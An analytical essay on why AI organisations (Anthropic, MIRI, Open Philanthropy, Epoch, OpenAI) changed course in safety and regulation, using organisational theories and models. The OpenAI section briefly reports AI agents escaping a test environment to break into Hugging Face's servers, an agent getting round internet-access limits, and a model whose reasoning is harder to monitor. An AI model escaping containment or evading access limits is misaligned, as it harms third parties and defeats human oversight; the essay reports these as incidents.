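On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

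Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also require labs to provide safety frameworks, reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers and regular assessments by independent evaluators. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

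In return, the bill would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks it does not. The government would have to show that nothing less restrictive than a stop order would work, the judge would not have to defer to the regulator, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin also found a clause that included the power to halt a model among the powers states would lose. A drafting gap left the clause without effect, but he suspects that Anthropic intended it to work. He suggests letting state attorneys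 general apply to the same court. This seems a clear improvement, because a single federal official could no longer block a case and a judge would still protect the company from weak ones.

Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Anthropic was more afraid of a government that enforced rules against it than of one that could not enforce rules against anyone. He quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called the bill "astonishingly bad", and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "pretty reasonable". Bullock still thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House of Representatives, mainly because Anthropic's draft gave the government less power to write rules and to shut down models in an emergency. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they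 expected a president to abuse them.

Anthropic's policy team seems to have made the decision to circulate the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs work, replied to critics in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that it had sent the text to a small number of congressional offices. He said some members of Congress would not support a law that left state regulation untouched, so Anthropic had to address their concerns. He promised to revise the parts on state powers. Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and blamed communication.

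Many employees probably learned of the draft from the press. Wiblin complained that Anthropic had promoted it in a way that made it very hard for insiders to object, and Mowshowitz published quickly partly so that employees could ask questions. Both hoped that staff would press the company to change course. In late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a $1 trillion company that had fallen out with the safety movement that helped to create it.

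### Three theories in which beliefs matter less

Sociologists have developed several theories that explain what organisations do without relying much on their members' convictions. Three of them are relevant here.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them to, and gain legitimacy by having them. Following the rules closely can interfere with the work, so organisations keep the rules on paper, avoid close inspection and carry on much as before, a practice called decoupling.

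Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) identified three pressures that make organisations in the same field become similar: demands from governments and other powerful bodies, a tendency to copy others when the best course is uncertain, and shared professional training. An organisation may therefore adopt a policy because its peers have it, whether or not the policy works.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation responds most to whoever supplies the resources it needs. The supplier's influence is greatest when the resource is important, the supplier is free to withhold it and there are few alternatives. Organisations also try to become less dependent, for example by finding other suppliers or lobbying for helpful laws.

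| | Pause pledge | Pentagon's terms | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling predicts | Keep the pledge and ignore it | Announce limits without enforcing them | Praise strong regulation publicly and seek weaker rules privately |
| Imitation predicts | Promise what rival labs promise | Accept the terms that rivals accept | Propose rules like those already in circulation |
| Resource dependence predicts | Drop a promise that threatens revenue and investment | Give in if the government is hard to do without | Limit the government's power to stop the business |
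| What Anthropic did | Rewrote the pledge openly | Refused and lost the contract | Circulated a bill that limited federal and state powers |

Decoupling fits the draft bill best. Anthropic had publicly called for strong regulation, then privately offered lawmakers a draft that many supporters of regulation thought weak. But Cimino described the draft as a compromise that did not include everything the company wanted, and a compromise can look like decoupling to people who see only the final text.

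The theory explains the pledge less well. A company that was only keeping up appearances would have had little reason to replace a popular promise with an unpopular explanation. The old policy also affected the company's work. Karnofsky credits it with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Real decoupling might have occurred if the pledge had stayed in force and the pressure to find models safe had grown. But the new safety goals are "not hard commitments", so it will be harder to tell whether Anthropic is failing to meet its own standards.

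Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling also fails to predict that Anthropic would refuse the Pentagon's terms. It fits Google's agreement much better, because that agreement states limits but provides no means of enforcing them.

Imitation helps explain how the scaling policy spread more than it explains why Anthropic changed it. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its own, but Anthropic was the first to weaken its policy, in February 2026. If DiMaggio and Powell's theory is right, other companies will now copy the weaker version, which is one of Williams and Freund's worries.

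Imitation more clearly fails to explain Anthropic's response to the Pentagon's terms, because OpenAI, xAI and Google all signed and Anthropic did not. But OpenAI and Google signed only after Anthropic had refused, so there was not yet a common practice to copy, which makes the failure a little less striking. Imitation explains the draft bill moderately well. The bill's threshold for blocking a model resembles one in California's law, and much of the rest resembles the FRONTIER Act. Yet Bullock credited Anthropic with proposing a bill at all, which he said was more than other frontier labs had done.

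Resource dependence best explains the bill. The government had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. From 12 to 30 June it used export controls to stop access to two of the company's models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. After that, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge, a high standard of proof and a single responsible agency. Wiblin, one of the bill's harshest critics, said he could understand why Anthropic did not want to give this administration wide discretion. The motive need not be purely commercial, since an employee who feared the abuse of government power would want similar safeguards.

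The theory also fits the end of the pledge, because a pause of several years would have driven away customers and investors. It explains Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon less well. The company depends on so many groups that almost any decision would please one of them. One could therefore explain the refusal by saying that the contract was small and that Anthropic depended more on researchers who might have left if it had given in. To test the theory, we would have to rank those groups before the decision. In early 2026 most people would probably have put the American government near the top and predicted that Anthropic would comply. The release pause of November is also hard to explain with the theory, because Amodei announced it 11 days after the company's shares began trading.

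Dependence and competition explain the pledge and the bill fairly well, and the leaders' convictions help most in explaining the refusal. Competition would have given the leaders a reason to drop the pledge whatever they believed, but Karnofsky's arguments probably affected when they dropped it and what replaced it.

### The replacement argument

Anthropic justified ending the pledge partly by arguing that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a version of the replacement argument, which has three premises.

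1. Other companies will build dangerous models whether or not the careful lab does.
2. A careful lab at the frontier does more good than whichever company would take its place. It has better safeguards, can study the most advanced models and can influence rivals and governments.
3. These benefits outweigh any harm the lab causes by making the race faster.

If all three are true, the careful lab should stay at the frontier even if AI is extremely dangerous. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the lab stays. If it leaves and a careless company takes over its customers and investors, the chance rises to 24%. If it leaves and nobody replaces it, competition eases and the chance falls to 16%. Let *r* be the probability that a careless company replaces it. The chance of catastrophe if the lab leaves is then

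24*r* + 16(1 − *r*) = 16 + 8*r* per cent.

This is more than 20% whenever *r* is above one-half, so the lab should stay if replacement is more likely than not.

Suppose an employee thinks the danger is twice as great in every case. The figures become 40%, 48% and 32%, but the lab should still stay if *r* is above one-half, so on these assumptions the size of the danger doesn't affect the choice. Amodei can therefore put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, as Wiblin reports, and still run a frontier lab without contradicting himself. A lab full of worried people could behave just like a lab full of unworried ones, and changing what it did would require changing their minds about replacement.

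The argument also appeals to people for reasons unrelated to its truth. It lets employees keep their jobs, shares and colleagues while still believing the work is dangerous. Staff at several rival labs seem to accept it about their own employer, though only one lab can be the most careful. If staff at the least careful lab are as confident as staff at the most careful one, their confidence is almost no evidence of how careful their lab is.

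But all the labs could be right if each compares itself with a careless newcomer that would take its place. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if three labs all continue. If only one leaves, a newcomer replaces it and the chance rises to 24%. If all three stop under an agreement that also binds newcomers, the chance falls to 5%. So each lab is right to stay while the others do, but all of them should want the agreement.

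So anyone who accepts the replacement argument for this reason should work hard for a collective slowdown. Anthropic has done some of this. In June it called for governments and developers to decide together when to slow down (The Business Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026), and in September Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. But the draft bill would work against a slowdown, because it would make it hard for the government to stop any lab, including a reckless one. Williams and Freund argued in March that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

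The dispute with the Pentagon also tests the argument. Rivals were willing to supply the military without Anthropic's limits, so the first premise was true, and a simple version of the argument implied that Anthropic should sign and do the work more carefully. Its leaders refused. They may have thought some uses were wrong even if another company would support them. They could also have argued that the terms would have prevented Anthropic from being careful, making it no better than its replacement.

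That reply is sound, but it also shows the argument's main danger, which is that a lab can use it to justify one concession after another to keep up with its rivals. Each concession makes the lab more like the company that would have replaced it. At some point the second premise stops being true, and employees who have accepted every earlier step may not notice. It would help to decide in advance which concessions would make staying pointless. Karnofsky has written a private document on when Anthropic should pause alone and says he may adapt it for publication. If he published it, employees could compare the company's decisions with a standard set before the pressure arose.

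## Safety organisations that changed course: MIRI and Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about whether advanced AI was dangerous a decade before he led the rewriting of Anthropic's pause pledge. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he ran, then began spending heavily on the problem. He had earlier been a prominent critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI later gave up its own main plan. A few people could set the direction of either organisation, so their members' beliefs should be especially likely to shape what they did.

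### MIRI: from building AI to calling for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such a system safe. According to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in rationality and in preventing human extinction. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should think and choose.

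In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme and kept most of it secret. Developers usually train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and nobody fully understands the resulting model. MIRI's researchers hoped to find another way to build AI, so that people could follow its reasoning. In 2019 MIRI reported that it had added eight research staff in two years, and it asked donors for another $1 million to keep growing (MIRI, 2019).

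The programme ended a year later. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject, but he thought the work was going too slowly to be ready before someone built AGI. Some staff left. Spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI (2025).

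MIRI's leaders spent two years looking for a better plan and in 2023 chose public advocacy, which they announced in January 2024. They had become even less hopeful about technical research, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

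The leaders still thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but they rated every other plan lower. This ranking mattered more to the decision than their overall pessimism. Suppose they had first given research a 5% chance of preventing disaster and a halt a 1% chance, then lowered research to 1% and raised a halt to 2%. They would have become more pessimistic overall but gained a new reason to campaign for a halt.

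In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI's new aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which was now mostly on governance.

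One staff member dissented in a footnote to the 2024 update, arguing that research was still MIRI's main strength and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and lab managers better than philosophical arguments. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work. It is hard to say whether either was right. By November 2026 some AI chief executives were calling for a slowdown, as MIRI had hoped, but a series of incidents with AI agents had given them other reasons to do so.

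### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky came across MIRI's ideas in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He found the ideas interesting, but noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He guessed that experts had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to state them. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he said MIRI was not a strong opportunity for donors, though he was open to changing his mind.

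Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He thought the experts' missing counterargument was the difference between an agent, which acts in the world to achieve a goal, and a tool, which works out an answer and leaves the decision to a person. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, but a tool might be much safer. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or ones MIRI had not answered clearly in writing.

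Karnofsky explained what changed his mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues ignored its risks without having a particular argument against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then published *Superintelligence* (2014), which made a case similar to MIRI's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and no critic used his tool argument. In early 2015, reports from a conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

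Bayes' rule shows why hearing no strong counterargument could be such strong evidence that none existed. Suppose Karnofsky had been 80% confident that experts had one, and thought that critics of a famous book would fail to produce it 20% of the time if it existed and 80% of the time if it didn't. Hearing none would cut his confidence from 80% to 50%, and a second, equally informative silence would cut it to 20%. The conference was probably weaker evidence than this, because the Future of Life Institute had organised it to discuss AI safety and many sceptics would have had little reason to attend.

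Grants followed fairly quickly. Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, helped fund a round of safety research in 2015. On 6 May the next year, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year. In August the organisation gave about $5.6 million to launch a research centre led by Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy also became a large funder of MIRI, giving it $4.38 million in 2020.

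In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his change of mind "a major factor" in these decisions. This is believable because Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give great weight to individual leaders' views. His posts from 2010 and 2012 also show what he thought before the change. No comparable record exists for the employees of OpenAI or Google, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a belief altering what an organisation did.

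### March's model of mutual learning

In both organisations, leaders revised what they taught everyone else. March (*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, 1991) modelled how an organisation and its members learn from each other, to study the balance between exploiting existing knowledge and exploring new possibilities. The model has four main rules.

- Reality has *m* dimensions, each with a value of 1 or −1. We can think of them as yes-or-no questions.
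- Each of *n* members has a belief of 1, 0 or −1 on every dimension, where 0 means no opinion. These beliefs are random at first. The organisational code, the stock of beliefs that the organisation teaches, starts at 0 on everything.
- In each round, members learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁, the speed of socialisation.
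- The code learns from the members who are right on more dimensions than it is. If it differs from this group's majority on a dimension, it adopts the majority's view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. Here *p*₂ measures how readily the code learns, and *k* is the number in the group who differ from the code minus the number who agree with it.

In March's model, members never observe reality or learn directly from one another, and they influence the organisation's code only if their beliefs are more accurate than the code's. DeGroot's averaging model instead gives people fixed influence weights, whether or not they are right.

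This example is a single round with three members and four questions. The right answer to every question is 1, and the code already contains opinions on two of them.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cara | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ana and Ben know more than the code contains, so their majority view can change it. Let *p*₂ be 0.5. On Q1 their answers match the code's, so it stays the same. On Q2 both differ from it, so *k* is 2 and the code switches to the right answer with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. On Q3 there is the same 75% chance that it switches to their wrong answer. Cara is right about Q3, but her answer has no effect because she does not know more overall than the code contains. On Q4 Ana and Ben disagree, so there is no majority view for the code to adopt.

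Meanwhile the members learn from the code as it stood at the start of the round. Cara may pick up the right answer to Q1, but Ana and Ben may give up their right answer to Q2. If socialisation is fast (*p*₁ = 0.9), the chance that they both give it up is 0.9² = 81%. There is also a 25% chance that the code fails to learn the answer from them in that round. These two events happen together about 20% of the time. Everyone then agrees on the wrong answer to Q2, and the code has nobody to learn the right one from. If socialisation is slow (*p*₁ = 0.1), the chance of this is only 0.25%.

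March simulated organisations with 30 dimensions and 50 members, running each setting 80 times. Fast socialisation led to earlier agreement but less knowledge in the end. The code did best by far when it learned quickly from members who were slow to learn from it. For any average learning speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a group whose members all learned at the same speed. Until the group reached agreement, slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge and fast learners gained most from it, so an individual has no obvious reason to be a slow learner.

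Moderate turnover can partly make up for fast socialisation. New members in the model knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were occasionally right where the code was wrong, so replacing people improved the code. When socialisation was slow, turnover made the code worse because people left before they had learned much.

Turnover matters more if the world changes. In March's model, each dimension of reality had a 2% chance of flipping each round. Without turnover, the members and the code converged and stopped learning, and their beliefs eventually became no better than guesses. Giving each member a 10% chance of being replaced each round prevented this. But March warned that turnover would help much less if the organisation sorted for recruits who already agreed with its code.

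### Do MIRI and Open Philanthropy resemble the model?

Like March's organisation, MIRI has had a distinctive set of beliefs to teach, and its researchers' views were fairly similar. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of them, the median respondent expected AGI in nine years, though one person said 52. We cannot tell from the poll whether the researchers learned these views at MIRI, already held them when they joined, or responded to the same evidence.

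MIRI's change of course does not fit March's model well. In the model, the code improves by learning from members who deviate from it. At MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares, who had the most influence over the code, lost confidence in their own programme after working on it for three years. They learned from experience, which March's members cannot do. The mathematicians who still believed in agent foundations were closer to his slow learners, and by mid-2024 some were looking to continue their work elsewhere. One person helping them wrote in a comment on a June newsletter from MIRI (2024) that they would be better off outside an organisation "not hopeful about their work".

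A bigger difference is that in March's model, the organisation can identify the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its code. Nobody can score MIRI's staff on their beliefs about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so MIRI has to decide whom to believe by reputation, seniority or the quality of their arguments. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) extended March's simulation and found that organisations should choose whom to learn from by performance rather than seniority, and should rely on recent performance, especially when the world is changing fast. This advice is hard to follow at MIRI, where there is so little performance to measure.

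MIRI's history suggests that feedback influenced which of its leaders' views changed. They could see whether their research was producing results, and they changed their methods when it was not. They have believed since about 2003 that advanced AI is extremely dangerous by default. Nothing has tested that belief as directly, though it may also have lasted because it is true.

Open Philanthropy fits the model slightly better, because Karnofsky eventually learned from people whose views had seemed strange to him. He also changed how he decided whom to learn from, giving less weight to missing expert endorsements and more to arguments that interested the relevant people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. He did this partly because he thought the movement had seen the danger of AI early. That was sensible if he was right about AI, but if he was wrong,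 he had started to trust a group more because it shared his mistake, which would make the mistake harder for him to notice.

### Deference in the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) raised a related concern about the whole field in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and extinction risk have merged into one community, in which recruitment and the production of knowledge reinforce each other. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In March's terms, the same people maintain the code, teach it to recruits and reward those who build on it.

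Most academic fields also train their own recruits and judge their own work, so the study does not show that the community's beliefs are false. Members of the community have argued publicly about their standards. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 update, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted to convince the wider world published its main views on a web forum rather than in journals. Another replied that academic publishing was at least ten times slower than writing for the media, and that forum posts reached decision-makers surprisingly often. A third said that this was no advantage if the posts were wrong, since many forum readers lack the expertise to tell. He also made a point that seems hard to answer, which was that MIRI had held its views for decades and so had had plenty of time to publish.

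Insiders have also worried about deference to particular people. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the community gave Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight, because he had made some dramatic early predictions about technology that did not come true. Critics replied that Garfinkel had selected predictions that failed, as he acknowledged, and that Yudkowsky had made some of them when he was very young. The same year, the safety researcher Neel Nanda made a more general case for deference in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, arguing that newcomers need not work out every question for themselves before doing useful work.

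March's results suggest that Garfinkel and Nanda could both be right. A newcomer who defers will usually know more than one who does not, because the code is more accurate than the average recruit's beliefs. But if every newcomer defers, nobody is left to correct the code. As a compromise, researchers could defer when choosing what to do but report their own estimates separately, so that colleagues can see how many independent opinions there are.

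### The split at Epoch AI

A difference in belief led people to leave Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, and his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett started Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Their stated goal was to automate all work. Many people in AI safety had valued Epoch's data as a way to prepare for dangerous AI, and some saw the new company as a betrayal.

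In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to critics who thought their work would destroy the world. The three complained that the safety community had no standard argument to answer, only a central figure, Yudkowsky. They had used much the same data as colleagues who were more worried, so the data alone had evidently not settled how worried to be.

Money is a plausible alternative explanation for why the founders started Mechanize. At launch, they pointed out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year in total, which suggests how large they thought the market could be. But they probably wouldn't have pursued automation if they had believed it was dangerous, so their beliefs mattered even if profit was the main attraction. In March's model, a dissenting member stays until their beliefs change the code or they give in. Because these three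 left, Epoch could no longer learn from them, and they no longer worked alongside their most informed critics.

### Did the funders set the course?

The strongest rival explanation is that MIRI and Open Philanthropy changed course to suit their funders. Resource dependence theory predicts this, particularly for MIRI, because Open Philanthropy supplied almost two-thirds of the roughly $7 million that MIRI received or was awarded in 2020.

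The timing of MIRI's change counts against this explanation. Its leaders gave up their research programme in a year when support for it was strong. They then planned the move to advocacy while MIRI relied largely on reserves from gifts made in 2020 and 2021, and it held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. MIRI still had about $16 million in reserve, and did not know how many of its research funders would pay for communications and policy work (MIRI, 2024).

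According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 people gave, including 195 new donors. In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These gifts came more than two years after MIRI changed course, so they could not have caused the change unless MIRI had expected them. But MIRI had warned that it would have to scale back drastically if nobody paid for the new strategy. Donors therefore probably had more effect on how long and on what scale MIRI could campaign than on what it campaigned for.

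Moskovitz is also, with his wife Cari Tuna, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The couple could presumably have refused to fund work on AI, so Karnofsky's change of mind would not have been enough on its own. Donors may also have influenced which subjects he considered. Open Philanthropy explains that GiveWell discussed AI with MIRI partly because GiveWell's audience was so interested in it, and Karnofsky recalls a growing number of questions about donating to MIRI in 2011. But the next year he responded with a long argument against donating. This suggests that the donors drew his attention to AI but did not decide his view of it.

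Funders' beliefs probably explain much more about organisations that needed Open Philanthropy's money to start or grow. The staff of a research group that began with an Open Philanthropy grant may have sincerely shared the funder's concerns, but the group might not have existed if Karnofsky had remained a sceptic.

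## OpenAI in 2026: researchers, executives and the company's stance on regulation

In 2026, OpenAI's executives went from resisting regulation to asking for it. Unlike Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about why he changed his mind about AI, they left no written record of their reasons. In the same months, they faced a serious accident, a large staff petition and a political backlash. Some of the company's researchers say they helped push it to change its position, while OpenAI says it was responding to what its own models could do.

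### From the July breach to the autumn's policy changes

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. On 28 July Sam Altman said in a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

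On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. By 25 September it had announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. Days later it scrapped the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports.

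OpenAI's public position on regulation changed over the same period. On 9 September the company called for mandatory national safety rules, and three days later Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that by the start of October OpenAI had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

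Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also backed out of a planned donation. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, and had pledged another $25 million. The New York Times reported on 30 September that they had backed out of the second donation, and Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) confirms this.

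### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The statement was therefore not a revolt against management. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

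People kept signing after publication. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed, later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8–10% of everyone who worked at a frontier lab. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI. That is a much smaller proportion of its staff than the 97% who signed the letter for Altman's return in 2023, but nobody's job or shares depended on the outcome this time, so the signatures are probably better evidence of what people thought.

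The letter's signatures are only rough evidence of what the signers believed, because people with very different views could agree to the text. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz praises the organisers for asking only for preparation and leaving out the most extreme risks, which let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for pacing should take.

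John Schulman, who had by then left Anthropic for another lab, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. The statement did this better than February's letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", because the labs' leaders could see one another's names on it.

### Did the researchers drive the changes?

Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and shape policy. Their employers are afraid to lose them because their skills are so scarce, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep such people. Wiblin similarly thinks public criticism of the labs works partly because companies worry that their own staff will come to see them as "the bad guys".

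An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate but bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is improving. Curi also reports that executives were adapting to the political backlash and had begun to treat some regulation as inevitable.

One way to test these accounts is to compare when staff asked for something with when OpenAI did it.

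| What some staff wanted | When they raised it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter security | Before late 2022 | OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026 |
| Less political money against regulation | By February 2026 | Brockman dropped his second donation by 30 September |
| Tools for pacing the whole industry | July 2026 | OpenAI endorsed the request within days |
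| Models whose reasoning people can still monitor | Over several months in 2026 | OpenAI agreed in principle in October, but the labs have no binding agreement |
| No training of new models | By November 2026 | OpenAI paused some training temporarily |

Security is the clearest case of staff asking for something long before they got it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said employees had taken their worries to top leaders and the board. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. But the complaints were about four years old when the large transfer of engineers came, in the month after the Hugging Face breach,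 so they were evidently not enough on their own.

Brockman's donation is better evidence of staff influence. In February some employees were already uncomfortable with the size of his political gifts, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, citing a WIRED interview. He replied that the company had never had universal consensus. By September he was telling colleagues that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here", in an internal message that Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes from the New York Times. Discontent among colleagues is an obvious reason to cancel a political donation, unlike a breach by AI agents.

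Even so, Brockman also wrote in his message that the group kept affecting how people saw OpenAI. Customers had organised a boycott of ChatGPT over his support for Donald Trump, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned against the group, claimed the cancellation as a success for outside pressure. The staff also won only half of what the critics wanted. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Leading the Future was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races in late October. The Brockmans' first $25 million had helped to pay for this. OpenAI describes the donation as personal.

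The strongest rival explanation is that executives and researchers were both reacting to the same incidents. If so, we would expect most changes to come soon after July, however long staff had been asking for them, which is roughly what happened. We would also expect leaders at other companies to move in the same direction. Gold reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for an international standards body and that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's researchers are very unlikely to have caused all of this.

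Incidents explain the pauses better than they explain OpenAI's support for the state bills. A company has an obvious reason to stop training a system that keeps escaping, but OpenAI could have responded to the breach by spending more on safety while continuing to oppose state regulation. The deciding factor in its support for the bills may have been pressure from researchers, or the wish to influence laws that seemed likely to pass anyway.

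The two accounts also overlap more than they seem to. Executives learn what their technology can do largely from the researchers who test it. In early September, for example, Pachocki acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was harder for people to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax. If findings like this changed Altman's mind, then OpenAI's policy followed its technology, and its researchers also influenced that policy by supplying information, without needing to threaten anyone.

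On this evidence, most of the changes probably would not have happened without the incidents, and researchers probably affected which changes OpenAI made and how soon. Showing that researchers had more influence than this would require an example of OpenAI giving them something important when neither the incidents nor politics gave it a reason to.

### The dominant coalition and sequential attention

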